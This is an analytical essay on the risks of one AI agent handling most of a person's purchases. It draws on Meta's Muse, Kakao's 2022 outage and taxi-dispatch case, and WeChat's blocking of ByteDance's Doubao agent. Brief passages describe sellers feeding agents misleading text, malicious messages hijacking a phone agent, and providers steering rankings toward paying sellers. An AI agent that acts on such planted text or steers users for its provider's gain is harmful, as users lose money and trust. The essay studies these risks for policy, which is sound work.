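# Risks of a single AI agent mediating most of a person's transactions

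## How one agent comes to stand between a person and everyone else

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing an order or sending a message, as well as answering questions. A personal agent acts for one person across many services. It can read the person's mail, keep their calendar, compare shops, pay bills and write to the plumber. The company that runs it is its provider. Personal agents reached the general public in 2026, often under the older name of assistants. Someone who hands most errands to one agent deals with shops, banks, airlines and even friends through a single company's software. That provider has its own interests, and its systems can fail.

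Muse, which Meta released in the United States in September 2026, is a good example of such an agent. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it differs from a chatbot because "it actually does the work". Muse has its own cloud computer with a browser. It fills in forms, negotiates, and keeps working after the person closes the app. Meta (2026) says it asks for approval before sending an email or buying anything. Most users pay nothing. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists the two paid plans at $20 and $100 a month.

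A provider whose agent handles most of what people buy is a gatekeeper, a company that others must go through to reach customers. EU law uses the word more narrowly, for companies that the European Commission has designated under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA imposes duties on these companies in advance, without requiring proof of abuse in each case. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the think tank Bruegel, Scott Morton (2026) describes AI assistants as becoming the central place where people write messages, make appointments, plan trips and shop.

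Search engines, marketplaces and super-apps can be gatekeepers too. A search engine returns a list of links, and the person picks one and often buys somewhere else. A marketplace such as Amazon sees the whole sale, but only inside its own shop, and the shopper can still see the alternatives. A super-app, which people use to message, pay, shop and reach many other companies' services, covers much more of daily life. But its users still open the taxi service or the pharmacy and choose there, and those companies have accepted the app owner's terms. A personal agent chooses for the person. It can also use a shop's ordinary website without any agreement between the shop and the agent's provider, so only shops that manage to block it are out of its reach.

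### One purchase from wish to refund

A person whose dishwasher has broken might ask an agent for a quiet one, under €600, fitted before Saturday. The agent's provider has other information besides this request. Earlier messages may give the width of the kitchen cupboard, the calendar may show eight guests on Saturday, and the person's email may contain last month's pay slip. *Algorithmic Consumers* (Gal and Elkin-Koren, 2017) lists stated preferences, sensor readings, emails, searches and past transactions among the data that such a system would use.

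At this point, the provider decides how its agent turns a vague wish into criteria and which questions it asks. Agents often do this badly. In autumn 2026, the card company Visa had 22 of them shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask necessary questions, such as whether the television had to work with games. Muse also makes suggestions unprompted, so sometimes the wish itself starts with the provider's software.

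The agent then looks for sellers, and what it finds depends on which technical connections the provider has chosen. LaMontagne's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You* describes several, including the Model Context Protocol, a standard from the AI company Anthropic that lets one agent query many outside databases. Some agents buy through a commerce protocol, in which the store gives the agent access to its checkout. Others use the store's web pages as a shopper would. Forter, a fraud-prevention firm, counted agents' orders across its network of merchants. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026) found that 80% went through store pages in the last week of November and 20% through a protocol. An agent that buys through a protocol can buy only from stores that support it. The person waiting for a dishwasher cannot easily tell that a shop is missing from the search.

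The provider has the most discretion over ranking. Someone has to decide how many euros a quieter motor is worth, whether a long guarantee matters more than fast delivery, and whether money from a seller should affect the ranking. Gal and Elkin-Koren observed that designers set these weights or let the system learn them from the user's past behaviour. Bob Hedges, a former chief data officer of Visa, told LaMontagne that without a disclosure rule, a provider can accept advertising money and need not tell consumers what drives a recommendation.

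If the price is negotiable, the agent has the buyer's €600 ceiling and Saturday deadline when it bargains, the two facts the seller would most like to have. The provider decides how much of this its agent reveals and how long it holds out. The provider could also pool this buyer with others who want the same machine, a tactic Gal and Elkin-Koren foresaw. Meta advertises Muse's bargaining with the examples of selling a car for more and lowering a bill.

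Payment has had the most careful engineering so far. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, digitally signed mandates set out what the agent may do. The intent, the cart and the payment each have a separate mandate, and the user can revoke them. A token replaces the card number. Muse can pay with a single-use card generated by Link, a digital wallet from the payment company Stripe. The provider decides which wallets its agent supports and when the agent asks for approval, and it can learn what the person bought, from whom and for how much. Asking for approval protects well against unwanted purchases but poorly against a skewed ranking, because the person accepts or rejects the dishwasher on offer and may know nothing of the others.

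If the dishwasher leaks, the agent has the receipt, the correspondence and the terms of the guarantee, and the provider's design determines whether it presses for a refund or settles for a repair. A provider that handles many such complaints can also learn more than any single buyer about which sellers disappoint. Link's protections cover damaged or lost items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases, which benefits buyers and gives them a reason to keep paying through Link. It is less clear who is responsible if the agent chose the machine badly. LaMontagne notes that there is no global consensus on whether the blame falls on the developer of the model, the company that deployed the agent or the user who approved the order.

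### What delegation offers

The idea of software that shops on a person's behalf is older than the technology. Gal and Elkin-Koren, two law professors at the University of Haifa, used the term "algorithmic consumers" for systems that identify a need, search for the best purchase and carry it out, possibly without consulting the person. Most earlier writing dealt with sellers' algorithms. Gal and Elkin-Koren credit the competition lawyers Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke with the seminal article in that field, on how these algorithms might help firms collude. Earlier writing on consumers' algorithms, for which they cite the same pair's book *Virtual Competition* (2016), treated them as tools that compare price and quality and so increase competition. Gal and Elkin-Koren added the case in which the algorithm makes the purchasing decision itself.

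Their argument for handing over the decision starts with time. Someone willing to spend two hours looking for a good deal can check a handful of offers, while software can check vastly more in that time. Software can also weigh more factors at once, and it doesn't tire. It can read the contract, which buyers rarely do, and catch a bad clause, and it can read offers in languages the buyer doesn't know. An early program called Farecast predicted changes in air fares with an accuracy above 70% by analysing fifty billion data points.

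Then there is the matter of pressure. Shops design their pages to sell, with countdown clocks, ticked boxes and cancellation links that take some finding, and these devices work on people who are hurried or anxious or just bored. Gal and Elkin-Koren point out that software feels no temptation at the chocolate stand by the till. The advertising trade has noticed: Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reports that agents are less susceptible to online advertisements aimed at humans. (Agents have weaknesses of their own that sellers can exploit, as Gal and Elkin-Koren also warned.)

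Van Loo (2026) gives a historical reason to welcome such help. American legislation of the 1930s strengthened unions and stockbrokers, who could act for workers and investors, but consumers got no equivalent. The law treated a purchase as a matter between one buyer and one seller, and the seller usually had the staff and the data. A cheap personal agent would give ordinary buyers something close to a broker, and the gain might be largest for people who find online shopping frightening or cannot work out how to do it.

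A person who shops by hand chooses from offers that search engines and marketplaces have already ranked, and some sellers have paid for their place. An imperfect agent that works across shops could still be an improvement. The Visa test suggests that many agents did not yet deliver that improvement in 2026, but their quality may well rise quickly.

### How much people had delegated by late 2026

Many people took shopping advice from AI, but very few let it buy for them. The National Retail Federation, the trade body of American retailers, found that 49% of holiday shoppers planned to use AI (Bennett, 2026, *Retail chief calls AI ‘magic’ as shoppers turn to chatbots*), with shares of 68% among Generation Z and 63% among millennials (Zeller, 2026, *Half of holiday shoppers plan to use AI this season*). Its figure for the long weekend from Black Friday to Cyber Monday was 59% (Bisaha, 2026,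 *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*). These figures are for gift ideas, research and bargain hunting. Wahba reports that 54% of adults had used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle a transaction. James (2026), in *Holiday shoppers only want a dash of AI for the gift hunt*, likewise found that shoppers were happy to have AI compare prices and narrow down ideas but wanted to control the buying themselves.

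AI agents completed only a tiny fraction of purchases. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents over the Black Friday weekend. Stripe's payments of all kinds totaled $40 billion over the same weekend a year earlier, so the agent orders equaled about one dollar in 2,000 of that. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts the agents' share at roughly one order in 6,150. The two figures are fairly consistent, since the average agent order on Forter's network was $218 and the average direct purchase was $98, which would make one order in 6,150 about one dollar in 2,800.

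Agent orders grew very fast from this base. Forter counted 197 times as many as in the peak season of 2025, and a few agents placed most of them. In the last week of November, some two months after its release, Muse placed 53% of agent orders on Forter's network, while xAI's Grok placed 19% and ChatGPT 18%. These figures cover only one firm's merchants, and shares in such a new market can change within a season. Nobody could say at the end of 2026 that most people's transactions ran through an agent, so the dangers of that arrangement have to be judged from related cases, experiments and the incentives already visible.

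### Four risks

Concentration of power is the risk that a few providers set the terms on which everyone else trades. If a third of a town's customers buy through one agent, a dishwasher shop that the agent leaves out loses those customers, and the provider can charge the shop to be included again. Controlling the agent's ranking gives the provider this power even if it sells nothing itself.

Lock-in means staying with a provider because the switching costs exceed the gain from a better one. Those costs include money, time and a temporary loss of quality, because a new agent serves the person less well for some months while it asks again about details such as the kitchen cupboard.

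An agent that handles most of a person's transactions can become a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it. People can use another shop when one shop's website goes down, but they may lose shopping, payments and messages at once if the agent goes down, an attacker gets into it, or the provider suspends the account. LaMontagne also warns that among connected agents, a single faulty prompt can set off a chain of unintended actions.

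Manipulation is any influence on the user's choices that works against the user's interest. Sellers can attempt it by feeding the agent misleading text. The provider can do it less visibly through steering, which means moving the user towards a choice that benefits the provider or a paying seller more than the user.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the user | €100 | €98 |
| Price | €80 | €82 |
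| User's gain | €20 | €16 |
| Seller's payment to the provider | €0 | €5 |

Each time an agent picks B, its user loses €4 and its provider gains €5. Over 250 such purchases a year, about five a week, the user loses €1,000 and the provider gains €1,250.

No single choice looks wrong. A user who checks the order will find a sensible product, worth €98, bought for €82. Yet the user loses €1,000 a year, a fifth of what they would have gained from these purchases. Half of the loss comes from higher prices, which the user can spot on a card statement if they know what the alternative would have cost. The other half comes from slightly worse goods and isn't recorded anywhere. Meta promises Muse's users a complete audit trail of what the agent has done and plans to do. This is useful, but a record of actions would show that the agent bought B. To find the loss, the user would also need a record of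 the offers the agent rejected.

The user in the example may even be content, with good reason. If shopping by hand would have gained them €12 after an hour's search, the steered agent's €16 is better and saves the hour. People will tend to compare the agent with life before it, since they don't have the honest agent worth €20 to compare it with.

The example applies only if the provider earns more from some sellers than from others. Landymore reports that Meta is relying on transaction fees from checkouts to offset the cost of running Muse. If the fee is the same for every product, it gives Meta no reason to favour B over A, but it does give Meta a reason to encourage purchases and to favour checkouts that pay the fee. Meta also says that Muse does not share conversations or stored data with its advertising systems, but a ranking can favour a seller without using advertising data.

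Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* that a better model would not help: "A more capable model is not a more benevolent model." In their view, it amplifies whatever objective its owner has set, so a company that rewards revenue gets a system that is better at producing revenue. They want agents that the user owns and controls, running largely on the user's device. LaMontagne reports that *The Coasean Singularity?*, a paper by economists, draws a similar distinction between agents that customers bring with them and agents that belong to a shop, which it compares to rented bowling shoes. Muse and its rivals fall between the two, because they work across shops, as a customer's own agent would, but the user does not own them.

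### Why several agents would help, and why people may keep one

Multi-homing, the use of several competing providers at the same time, would reduce all of these risks. A shop that one agent leaves out could reach the same customer through another. A user with two working accounts has already done most of the work of switching, and can use one agent if the other has an outage. The simplest test for steering is to ask both agents for a dishwasher. If one returns A and the other B, the user can compare them and find the missing €4.

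With competition, a provider afraid of losing the user could also give them €4 of the seller's €5 to cover their loss and keep €1, so even a paid recommendation would leave the user no worse off. But users would have to notice the loss, and Gal and Elkin-Koren doubted that they would. They compared the algorithm's choice to a "credence good", an economist's term for things like car repairs and medical procedures whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. Two agents may also be less independent than they look. If both pay through the same wallet or run in the same data centre, one fault can stop both, and if both take commissions from the same seller, both may recommend B.

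People may settle on one agent anyway, even without coercion. The most important reason is shared context. Zhang and colleagues argue that good help depends on signals scattered across apps, such as meetings, location, budget and current screen content, and that a service confined to one app works from a partial and biased picture. By the same logic, an agent that handles half of a person's affairs is worse than one that handles all of them. The dishwasher agent, for example, needs access to the calendar. Splitting the work between two agents means either telling both everything or accepting that each will sometimes not know what the other has done, and that they will occasionally double-book an evening.

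Stored credentials also encourage people to use a single agent. Each service a person connects to Muse means another permission to consider and another login in its secure storage, and a second agent would need the whole set again. A careful person has a further reason to stop at one, since every additional agent with access to their bank and mail gives thieves another way in. Using only one agent reduces that risk but makes the single point of failure worse.

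Defaults can also steer people toward one agent. Most people carry one phone, and Scott Morton stresses that an agent has to run well on that phone to reach them. The maker of the operating system decides which agent answers when someone holds down the home button and which agents can see what is on the screen. She compares this to search, where Google paid tens of billions of dollars a year for default placement, which kept rivals from getting the queries they needed to improve. She fears that AI services will tip, with one firm getting so far ahead in users and data that others cannot catch up. She grants that competition among Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI was lively in mid-2026. A person with one phone could also still use several agents. Draft measures that the European Commission issued in April 2026 would let an Android phone listen for several wake phrases at once, so its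 owner could call on whichever agent suited the task.

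## KakaoTalk: a national outage and a dispute over taxi dispatch

South Koreans relied on one company for much of daily life well before AI agents could shop. KakaoTalk began in 2010 as a messaging app and gained about 90% of the Korean market. Its owner, Kakao, turned the app into a super-app by adding payments, banking, games and taxi-hailing. In 2022 a fire stopped many of these services at once. Kakao has also spent years in a legal dispute over whether it sent taxi passengers to its own drivers.

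### The fire at Pangyo

On Saturday 15 October 2022, at about 3:30 p.m., a fire broke out at a data centre in Pangyo, south of Seoul. SK C&C, a technology company, ran the centre, which held servers for Kakao and for Naver, Korea's other large internet company. According to Daum News' *ICT Ministry completes its probe of Kakao service outage*, the fire started in a battery room on the third basement level. Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Announce Measures Next Month* (2022) reports that KakaoTalk, the Daum web portal, the taxi app Kakao T, the reading app KakaoPage and the payment service KakaoPay all went down. Kang (2022) adds that the outage halted services from banking to online deliveries.

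The fire was out by late Saturday night, but the services took longer to return. Asia Economy reports a nationwide blackout of about 10 hours. W.Media's *Korea ICT Ministry Addresses Data Centers Safety Measures* (2022) gives 10 hours to two days for the messenger and affiliated services, and Daum News puts the whole outage at 127 hours, just over five days. The longest figure presumably runs until Kakao had restored everything.

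The damage could also reach companies with no servers in Pangyo. DatacenterDynamics notes that a great many Korean businesses use KakaoTalk to identify their customers. A shop that relies on a Kakao log-in may be unable to sign customers in during an outage, even if its own servers are working. Choi and Cha write in *Announcement of Digital Service Disruption Investigation Results by Relevant Ministries* that the government received about 105,000 reports of damage. Far more people must have lost a service, since most of the population used KakaoTalk and few people report an unsent message.

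Kakao's co-chief executive, Whon Namkoong, resigned within days. In December the science ministry gave SK C&C, Kakao and Naver a month to propose improvements. The ministry found that SK C&C had no detailed plan for such a fire and had never drilled for one, Cha reports in *Ministry of Science and ICT*. The batteries' temperature had looked normal until just before the fire, so the ministry wanted more than temperature sensors. The science minister also backed a bill to prevent a repeat of the outage, according to Cha in *Q&A Lee Jong-ho*. The communications regulator wanted companies to notify users when free services fail.

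### Why separate services failed together

In a correlated failure, services that would otherwise break down at different times break down together because they depend on the same part. Kakao's services shared a building, and many other companies' services relied on Kakao's log-in.

Suppose a person uses three unrelated companies for messages, payments and taxis, and each service is down one day in 100. All three will be down on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. Now suppose one company runs all three services on a shared system that fails one day in 1,000. Each service is ten times more reliable, which is a benefit of using a large provider, but all three now fail together about once every three years, a thousand times as often as before.

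Whether that is a good trade depends on how well one service can substitute for another. Someone whose payment app is down can message a friend to borrow cash, and someone whose messenger is down can take a taxi to the friend's house. These workarounds are unavailable when all three services fail at once, so a day without all three can cause much more than three times the harm of a day without one.

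A second data centre protects against a fire in the first if it can take over without relying on anything in the burning building, which Kakao's backup systems did not do. Seungjin Lee (2022) reports that Kakao's review blamed a lack of redundancy between data centres and the absence of a "control tower", a central team to direct the response. The ministry criticised Kakao in particular, although Naver also had an outage.

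A personal agent's provider could have the same kind of fire, but in some ways the effects would be milder. Shops and banks would stay open, and customers could still visit their websites. An agent's user can also switch to another one alone, whereas changing messengers is pointless unless one's friends change too.

Unfinished tasks would be a bigger problem. A Kakao T user can open a rival taxi app during an outage, or hail a taxi on the street, because a new ride does not depend on the last one. But suppose an agent goes down two days before it was due to have a dishwasher fitted. Its user may not know whether the order went through, which shop took it or what the agent agreed about delivery. If they order again, they could end up with two dishwashers. If the agent opened the shop account and stored the password, the user must recover the account before they can even check, and a rival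 agent would face the same obstacles. Providers could reduce this problem by regularly sending each user a list of open tasks, order numbers and accounts to keep somewhere else, since users can't reach an audit trail on the provider's own servers while those servers are down.

Kakao plans to split in two on 1 February 2027, with KakaoTalk and the AI business together in a company called Kakao AI, according to 정 (2026), in *'김범수 무죄 확정' 카카오 "불확실성 완전 해소⋯더 큰 사랑받는 기업 되겠다"*. If an agent from that company used the KakaoTalk log-in, a log-in failure would disable the agent as well as the other services that use the log-in.

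### Which taxi gets the passenger

Kakao T's general calls are open to any taxi on the app, and the passenger pays no booking fee. Its Blue calls cost up to 3,000 won extra and go only to Kakao T Blue, a taxi franchise that the group's ride-hailing arm, Kakao Mobility, launched in March 2019. Blue drivers also take general calls, so Kakao Mobility has to choose between its own franchise's drivers and independent drivers for those calls.

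Independent drivers suspected early on that dispatch was unfair, but they could see only the calls that reached them. Bu reports in *Taxi Industry's 'Kakao Call Favoritism' Conflict Settled...Lawsuit Dropped* that a taxi union took legal advice in 2020 on suing over it and concluded that a case would be too difficult.

The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), the country's competition authority, had the power to demand internal records. In February 2023 it accused Kakao Mobility of self-preferencing, which means that an intermediary favours its own products over rivals'. The OECD's *Monopolisation, Moat Building and Entrenchment Strategies* (2024) includes the KFTC's account. According to the KFTC, Kakao Mobility gave drivers in its Blue taxi franchise priority on general calls and spared them unprofitable trips of under a kilometre. Between May 2019 and July 2021, Blue drivers took 35 to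 321 more rides a month than independent drivers and earned 1.04 to 2.21 times as much, which gave independent drivers a reason to join. Blue's share of franchise taxis rose from 14.2% in 2019 to 73.7% in 2021, while Kakao T kept more than 90% of the market for general calls. The KFTC fined the company 27.1 billion won (about €19 million) and ordered it to remove the discrimination from its dispatch system.

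The main dispute, described in Eunju Lee's *'Secret Preferential Treatment for Own Employees' at Kakao Mobility*, was about a dispatch rule that looked neutral. Until April 2020, a call went mainly to the driver who could reach the passenger soonest. Kakao Mobility then began to factor in the acceptance rate, the share of calls a driver takes, and gave the first offer to drivers above a threshold of 40% or 50%. Independent drivers saw the destination and had five seconds to decide. Blue drivers got their calls automatically and could not refuse, so their acceptance rates were bound to be higher.

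The KFTC also had evidence of intent. Kakao Mobility had worked out beforehand that about 73% of dispatches would go to Blue drivers. In a work chat, employees wrote that if the priority for Blue drivers became known, "the KFTC will catch us". The company had not told drivers about the change. It defended this in The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Mobility "Regret Fair Trade Commission's 'Call Steering' Judgment... Plans Administrative Lawsuit* by saying that a platform's algorithm is a trade secret.

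### What the rule did for passengers

Kakao Mobility had a good argument for the rule. Many drivers turned down short or inconvenient trips, and passengers waited while the app offered the trip to one driver after another. The company said that after the change, the share of calls matched with a taxi rose by nine percentage points and the average time to get a match fell by 43%. The KFTC replied that passengers then waited longer for the taxi to arrive, because cars dispatched under the rule tended to come from further away.

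Both claims can be true, because a passenger waits first for a driver to accept and then for the taxi to arrive. If finding a driver used to take two minutes, a 43% cut saves about 50 seconds. If the taxi then takes an extra minute to arrive, the passenger waits longer overall, though passengers who would otherwise have found no taxi still benefit.

The threshold is hard to judge from outside, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an independent taxi is three minutes closer than a Blue taxi whose driver is certain to accept. If the app tries the independent driver first, the passenger saves three minutes when that driver accepts and loses *d* minutes when they refuse. Trying the closer driver first saves time on average if their acceptance rate is above *d* / (*d* + 3).

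| Time lost to a refusal | Break-even acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 3% |
| 30 seconds | 14% |
| 2 minutes | 40% |
| 3 minutes | 50% |

If a refusal delays the passenger by only the five seconds a driver has to decide, a threshold of 40% or 50% is far too high and mostly diverts calls to Blue. If a refusal tends to add two or three minutes, because other drivers also refuse or the Blue taxi has gone by then, a company with no taxis of its own might choose the same threshold. Only the company's records can show how long the delay tends to be. The special treatment of trips under a kilometre is harder to defend on these grounds, because someone going 800 metres also wants a driver who won't refuse.

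### The courts

The Seoul High Court cancelled the fine and the orders on 22 May 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Seoul High Court Cancels 27.1 Billion Won Fine Against Kakao Mobility*. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *Antitrust Litigation 2025* that the court appears to have accepted that the system assigned taxis based on how likely drivers were to accept, so that passengers got a taxi faster. They add that the court appears to have found no intent to favour a group of drivers.

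Kim & Chang's *South Korea*, written by the winning side's lawyers, gives a fuller list of the court's reasons. By their account, the court held that the two groups worked on such different terms that comparing them could not show discrimination. It also held that the KFTC had not clearly specified how independent drivers lost out, and that its figures on their lost business were unreliable because other factors affected them. The objection to the figures has some merit, because drivers who cannot refuse calls will complete more rides even under a fair rule, so a gap in rides or income does not measure favouritism. The court's first reason is more worrying, because Kakao Mobility had set the different terms. If a company can create a difference between two groups and then cite it as a defence, it can easily get around a ban on discrimination.

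The KFTC appealed, and the case was still before the Supreme Court at the end of November 2026, according to *과징금 취소돼도 남는 청구서⋯소송 수년, 비용ㆍ낙인은 기업 몫* (조, 2026). The article, which takes the companies' side in such disputes, says that a big case can cost over a billion won in outside legal fees, that a company cannot recover most of this even if it wins, and that its reputation suffers whatever the outcome.

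Two rulings on Naver suggest how the Supreme Court may approach the appeal. The KFTC had accused Naver of adjusting its shopping search to favour sellers in its own marketplace. In *2023두32709 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (October 2025), the Supreme Court (대법원) held that Korean law gives a dominant platform no general duty to treat rivals' services the same as its own. The KFTC must prove both a concrete risk to competition and an intent to restrict it, whereas the EU's DMA bans self-preferencing by gatekeepers without such proof. The court added that studying how a change will affect results is normal business. It also objected that the KFTC had selected, out of dozens of changes, five that helped Naver, which could give a distorted picture of the company's real purpose.

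Three weeks later, in 대법원's *2023두38219 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (2025), the court considered the extra ranking weight Naver gave to some of its own videos. The court thought the extra weight might be reasonable and might benefit viewers, because Naver had checked those videos for quality.

According to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*, a KFTC director complained that the shopping ruling was a step backwards on platform power. The law professor Yong Lim read it more narrowly, as requiring evidence in each case. On that reading, the KFTC could still win the taxi appeal, because independent taxi drivers had no comparable alternative to an app with over 90% of the market, while Naver's rivals made most of their sales to customers who came to them directly, and their sales kept growing. But under the Naver ruling, Kakao Mobility's 73% forecast is weak evidence of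 intent by itself, and the KFTC would still have to show that Blue grew because of the dispatch rule and not because passengers or drivers preferred Blue.

In a second case, the KFTC found that Kakao Mobility had demanded real-time operating data from four rival taxi franchises, including Uber Taxi and Tada, and threatened to cut their drivers off from Kakao T calls if they refused (The Korea Times, 2024). The KFTC fined the company 15.1 billion won and referred it to prosecutors, according to Jeon and colleagues. At the criminal trial, the defence argued that the law cannot force even a monopolist to share the source of its competitiveness, according to 이데일리's *'콜 차단 의혹' 카카오모빌리티 "거래상 지위 남용 조건 충족 안 해* (2026). The company's challenge to the fine was still before the Seoul High Court in late November 2026.

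### The same rule in a personal agent

An agent's provider could favour its partners by using a measure much like the acceptance rate. Orders through a commerce protocol will probably fail less often than orders through ordinary web pages. If the provider ranks shops by the share of orders that succeed, partners that support its protocol will rank higher. The provider can truthfully say that users get fewer failed orders, even if the partners also pay it a commission. It could also demand live sales data from shops that want orders from the agent, as Kakao Mobility allegedly did with its rivals.

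Proof might be harder to find than in the taxi case. Nearly every taxi passenger wants a car soon, so investigators can measure the wait. No single measure captures how quiet a dishwasher is, how pleasant a hotel is and how reliable a plumber is. The KFTC could also point to a threshold in a dispatch rule, whereas an AI model that compares sellers may contain no explicit rule.

But agents are easier to experiment on than taxi fleets. An investigator can give an agent the same request hundreds of times, vary only which of two shops pays the provider, and count how often the recommendation changes. No one can repeat a night of taxi dispatch in Seoul with the same passengers and taxis but a different dispatch rule.

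## WeChat: its mini-programs, its own agent and the phone agent it shut out

China's WeChat covers even more of daily life than KakaoTalk. In December 2025 it stopped working for people who let a rival company's AI agent operate it. Six months later WeChat's owner, Tencent, began testing its own agent, Xiaowei, which can order from the businesses inside WeChat.

### One account for messages, money and shops

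WeChat began in 2011 as a messaging app. *On super apps and app stores* (Jia, Nieborg and Poell, 2022) describes how Tencent added social networking, video and payments, and in 2017 opened the app to other companies through mini-programs. These are small apps of at most 12 MB that run inside WeChat on any make of phone and need no download. By 2020 there were about 3 million of them, roughly the same as the number of ordinary apps in China.

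A customer in a noodle shop can scan a code on the table with WeChat to open the menu as a mini-program. They don't need to register or type a card number, because WeChat confirms who they are and they pay with WeChat Pay. If they like the noodles, they can send the shop's page to a friend in a chat. The shop doesn't have to persuade anyone to install its app. These benefits to customers and shops largely explain why so many shops joined.

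Tencent supplies the programming tools for mini-programs, sets the design standards, reviews each mini-program and has strict rules on how users may share them. A private individual can publish a mini-program but cannot sell through it or accept WeChat Pay. Tencent is also the largest shareholder in Weimob and Youzan, two companies that sell software for mini-programs. Jia and colleagues conclude that Tencent is not the neutral intermediary it presents itself as.

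Tencent chose not to give WeChat a store for mini-programs, so businesses had to find their own customers, mostly by printing codes. According to 钛媒体's *小微灰度的第130天*, WeChat's lead developer, Allen Zhang, promised about ten years ago that WeChat would not classify, rank or recommend mini-programs. (The article is labelled as AI-generated, though it quotes Tencent's guidelines at length.) In October 2026 some users found a redesigned mini-program page with a search box, categories and space for recommendations. WeChat can't keep the old promise if it offers an agent, because the agent has to pick a shop when someone asks for "a coffee" without naming one.

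### Links, accounts and messages

Tencent had power over people and businesses well before it had an agent. Until 2021, WeChat blocked links to products on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. Users got around this by copying a string of characters and opening Taobao, which recognised the string and showed the product. In 2020 WeChat also blocked links from two workplace apps, Alibaba's DingTalk and ByteDance's Feishu. Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) reports that Tencent cited threats to privacy.

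Tencent can also suspend a person's account. In October 2022 a protester hung banners against Xi Jinping from a bridge in Beijing, and WeChat suspended many users who had shared pictures of them. Some posted apologies on Weibo, another social network, and begged Tencent to restore their accounts. Some suspensions block only posting or group chats, but a full one can cut a person off from contacts, payments and mini-programs together, much as the Kakao outage did to a whole country. A suspended user has to appeal to Tencent itself, whereas an outage on that scale gets a government's attention the same day.

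Tencent makes these suspensions partly to comply with Chinese law, which obliges it to remove banned material and tie accounts to real identities. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found in 2016 that WeChat blocked chat messages containing certain keywords without telling either person, so a message looked sent to the sender but never arrived. In 2020 the group found that WeChat also scanned files and images sent between accounts registered outside China, and used the results to expand the list of content it blocked for accounts registered in China.

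An agent would give censors and police more information, because its provider sees people's plans and purchases as well as their messages. The provider could also drop a bookshop from a list of suggestions without telling the user, just as WeChat drops messages without notice. However, 虎嗅网's *微信推出AI助手小微 或成为全球用户规模第二的AI助手* (2026), a review of the test version, found that WeChat was still reluctant to let Xiaowei search a user's entire chat history.

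### The orders of 2021

In April 2021 China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, for a practice known as "choose one of two". Alibaba had told merchants not to open shops on rival platforms or take part in rivals' sales events, and had punished some that did by lowering them in its search results. This kind of threat works because the platform making it is much larger than its rivals. A merchant that makes 70% of its sales through Alibaba and 10% through a rival will give up the 10%, even if the rival charges lower fees. Once enough merchants leave, the rival has little left to attract shoppers. In October the regulator fined the food-delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan for the same practice.

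In September 2021 China's industry ministry told Tencent, Alibaba and other companies to stop blocking each other's links. From 17 September WeChat users could open external links in one-to-one chats, and in November WeChat began a trial allowing shopping links in group chats.

After these measures, merchants could sell on several platforms with less fear of punishment, and people could open Taobao links that friends sent them on WeChat. But Taobao did not accept WeChat Pay until September 2024, three years later. The ministry's order covered links to other companies' pages and did not give any company's software the right to act inside WeChat on a person's behalf.

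### The phone that could use every app

On 1 December 2025, TikTok's owner ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE launched the Nubia M153, a phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built in. Lv, Li and Zheng report in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* that the phone cost 3,499 yuan ($495) and was available only to developers and people in the industry. It sold out at once. Caixin describes a demonstration video in which Doubao compared prices across shopping apps and booked a restaurant table. Doubao could operate Taobao, JD.com, Pinduoduo and Trip.com, none of which belongs to ByteDance.

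An ordinary Android app cannot press buttons in another app. Doubao could, because the phone gave it a permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which phone makers normally keep for their own system software. With this access, it could read the screen and simulate taps, and apps could not distinguish its taps from the owner's. ByteDance therefore did not need an agreement with Taobao or a technical connection to it. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) contrasts this with Samsung's Galaxy S26, which relies mainly on access that 200 leading apps have granted.

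The app owners reacted within two days. On 3 December users reported that WeChat had logged them out when Doubao tried to operate it, with a message about an abnormal login environment. Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told customers through their apps to turn the assistant off before continuing. Taobao, the payment app Alipay and Tencent's game *Honor of Kings* restricted it too. WeChat denied having taken any specific action and suggested that users had triggered its existing security controls. ByteDance gave way. It first disabled Doubao's control of WeChat, then limited what the assistant could do in financial apps and games.

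The phone lost much of what made it special in less than three weeks. ByteDance had the technology, a willing phone maker and buyers. But hardly anyone in China can do without WeChat, so a phone that might log its owner out of it is not much use.

### How good was the security argument?

Critics called Doubao a burglar with "god's fingertips". An agent that can see and press everything on a phone is an attractive target because an attacker who tricks it with a malicious message may get into every app at once. Doubao's team replied on Weibo that the assistant used this access only after the user had authorised it, left payments and identity checks to the user, and did not keep screen content in the cloud for training. But the assistant had to send images of the screen to ByteDance's servers to work out its next step. In a widely shared video, a user found their bank balance visible in Doubao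 on other devices where they had logged in, although nobody had stolen anything.

The banks had the strongest case for blocking the agent. Sacks reports that they could not distinguish its actions from the customer's. Banks look for signs that software is operating an account, because thieves use such software too. The following example uses invented numbers to show what happens to this check when honest customers start using agents.

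| | No agents | Agents run 1% of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a day | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sessions run by thieves' software | 100 | 100 |
| Honest sessions that look automated | 100 | 10,100 |
| Chance that a flagged session is theft | 50% | 1% |

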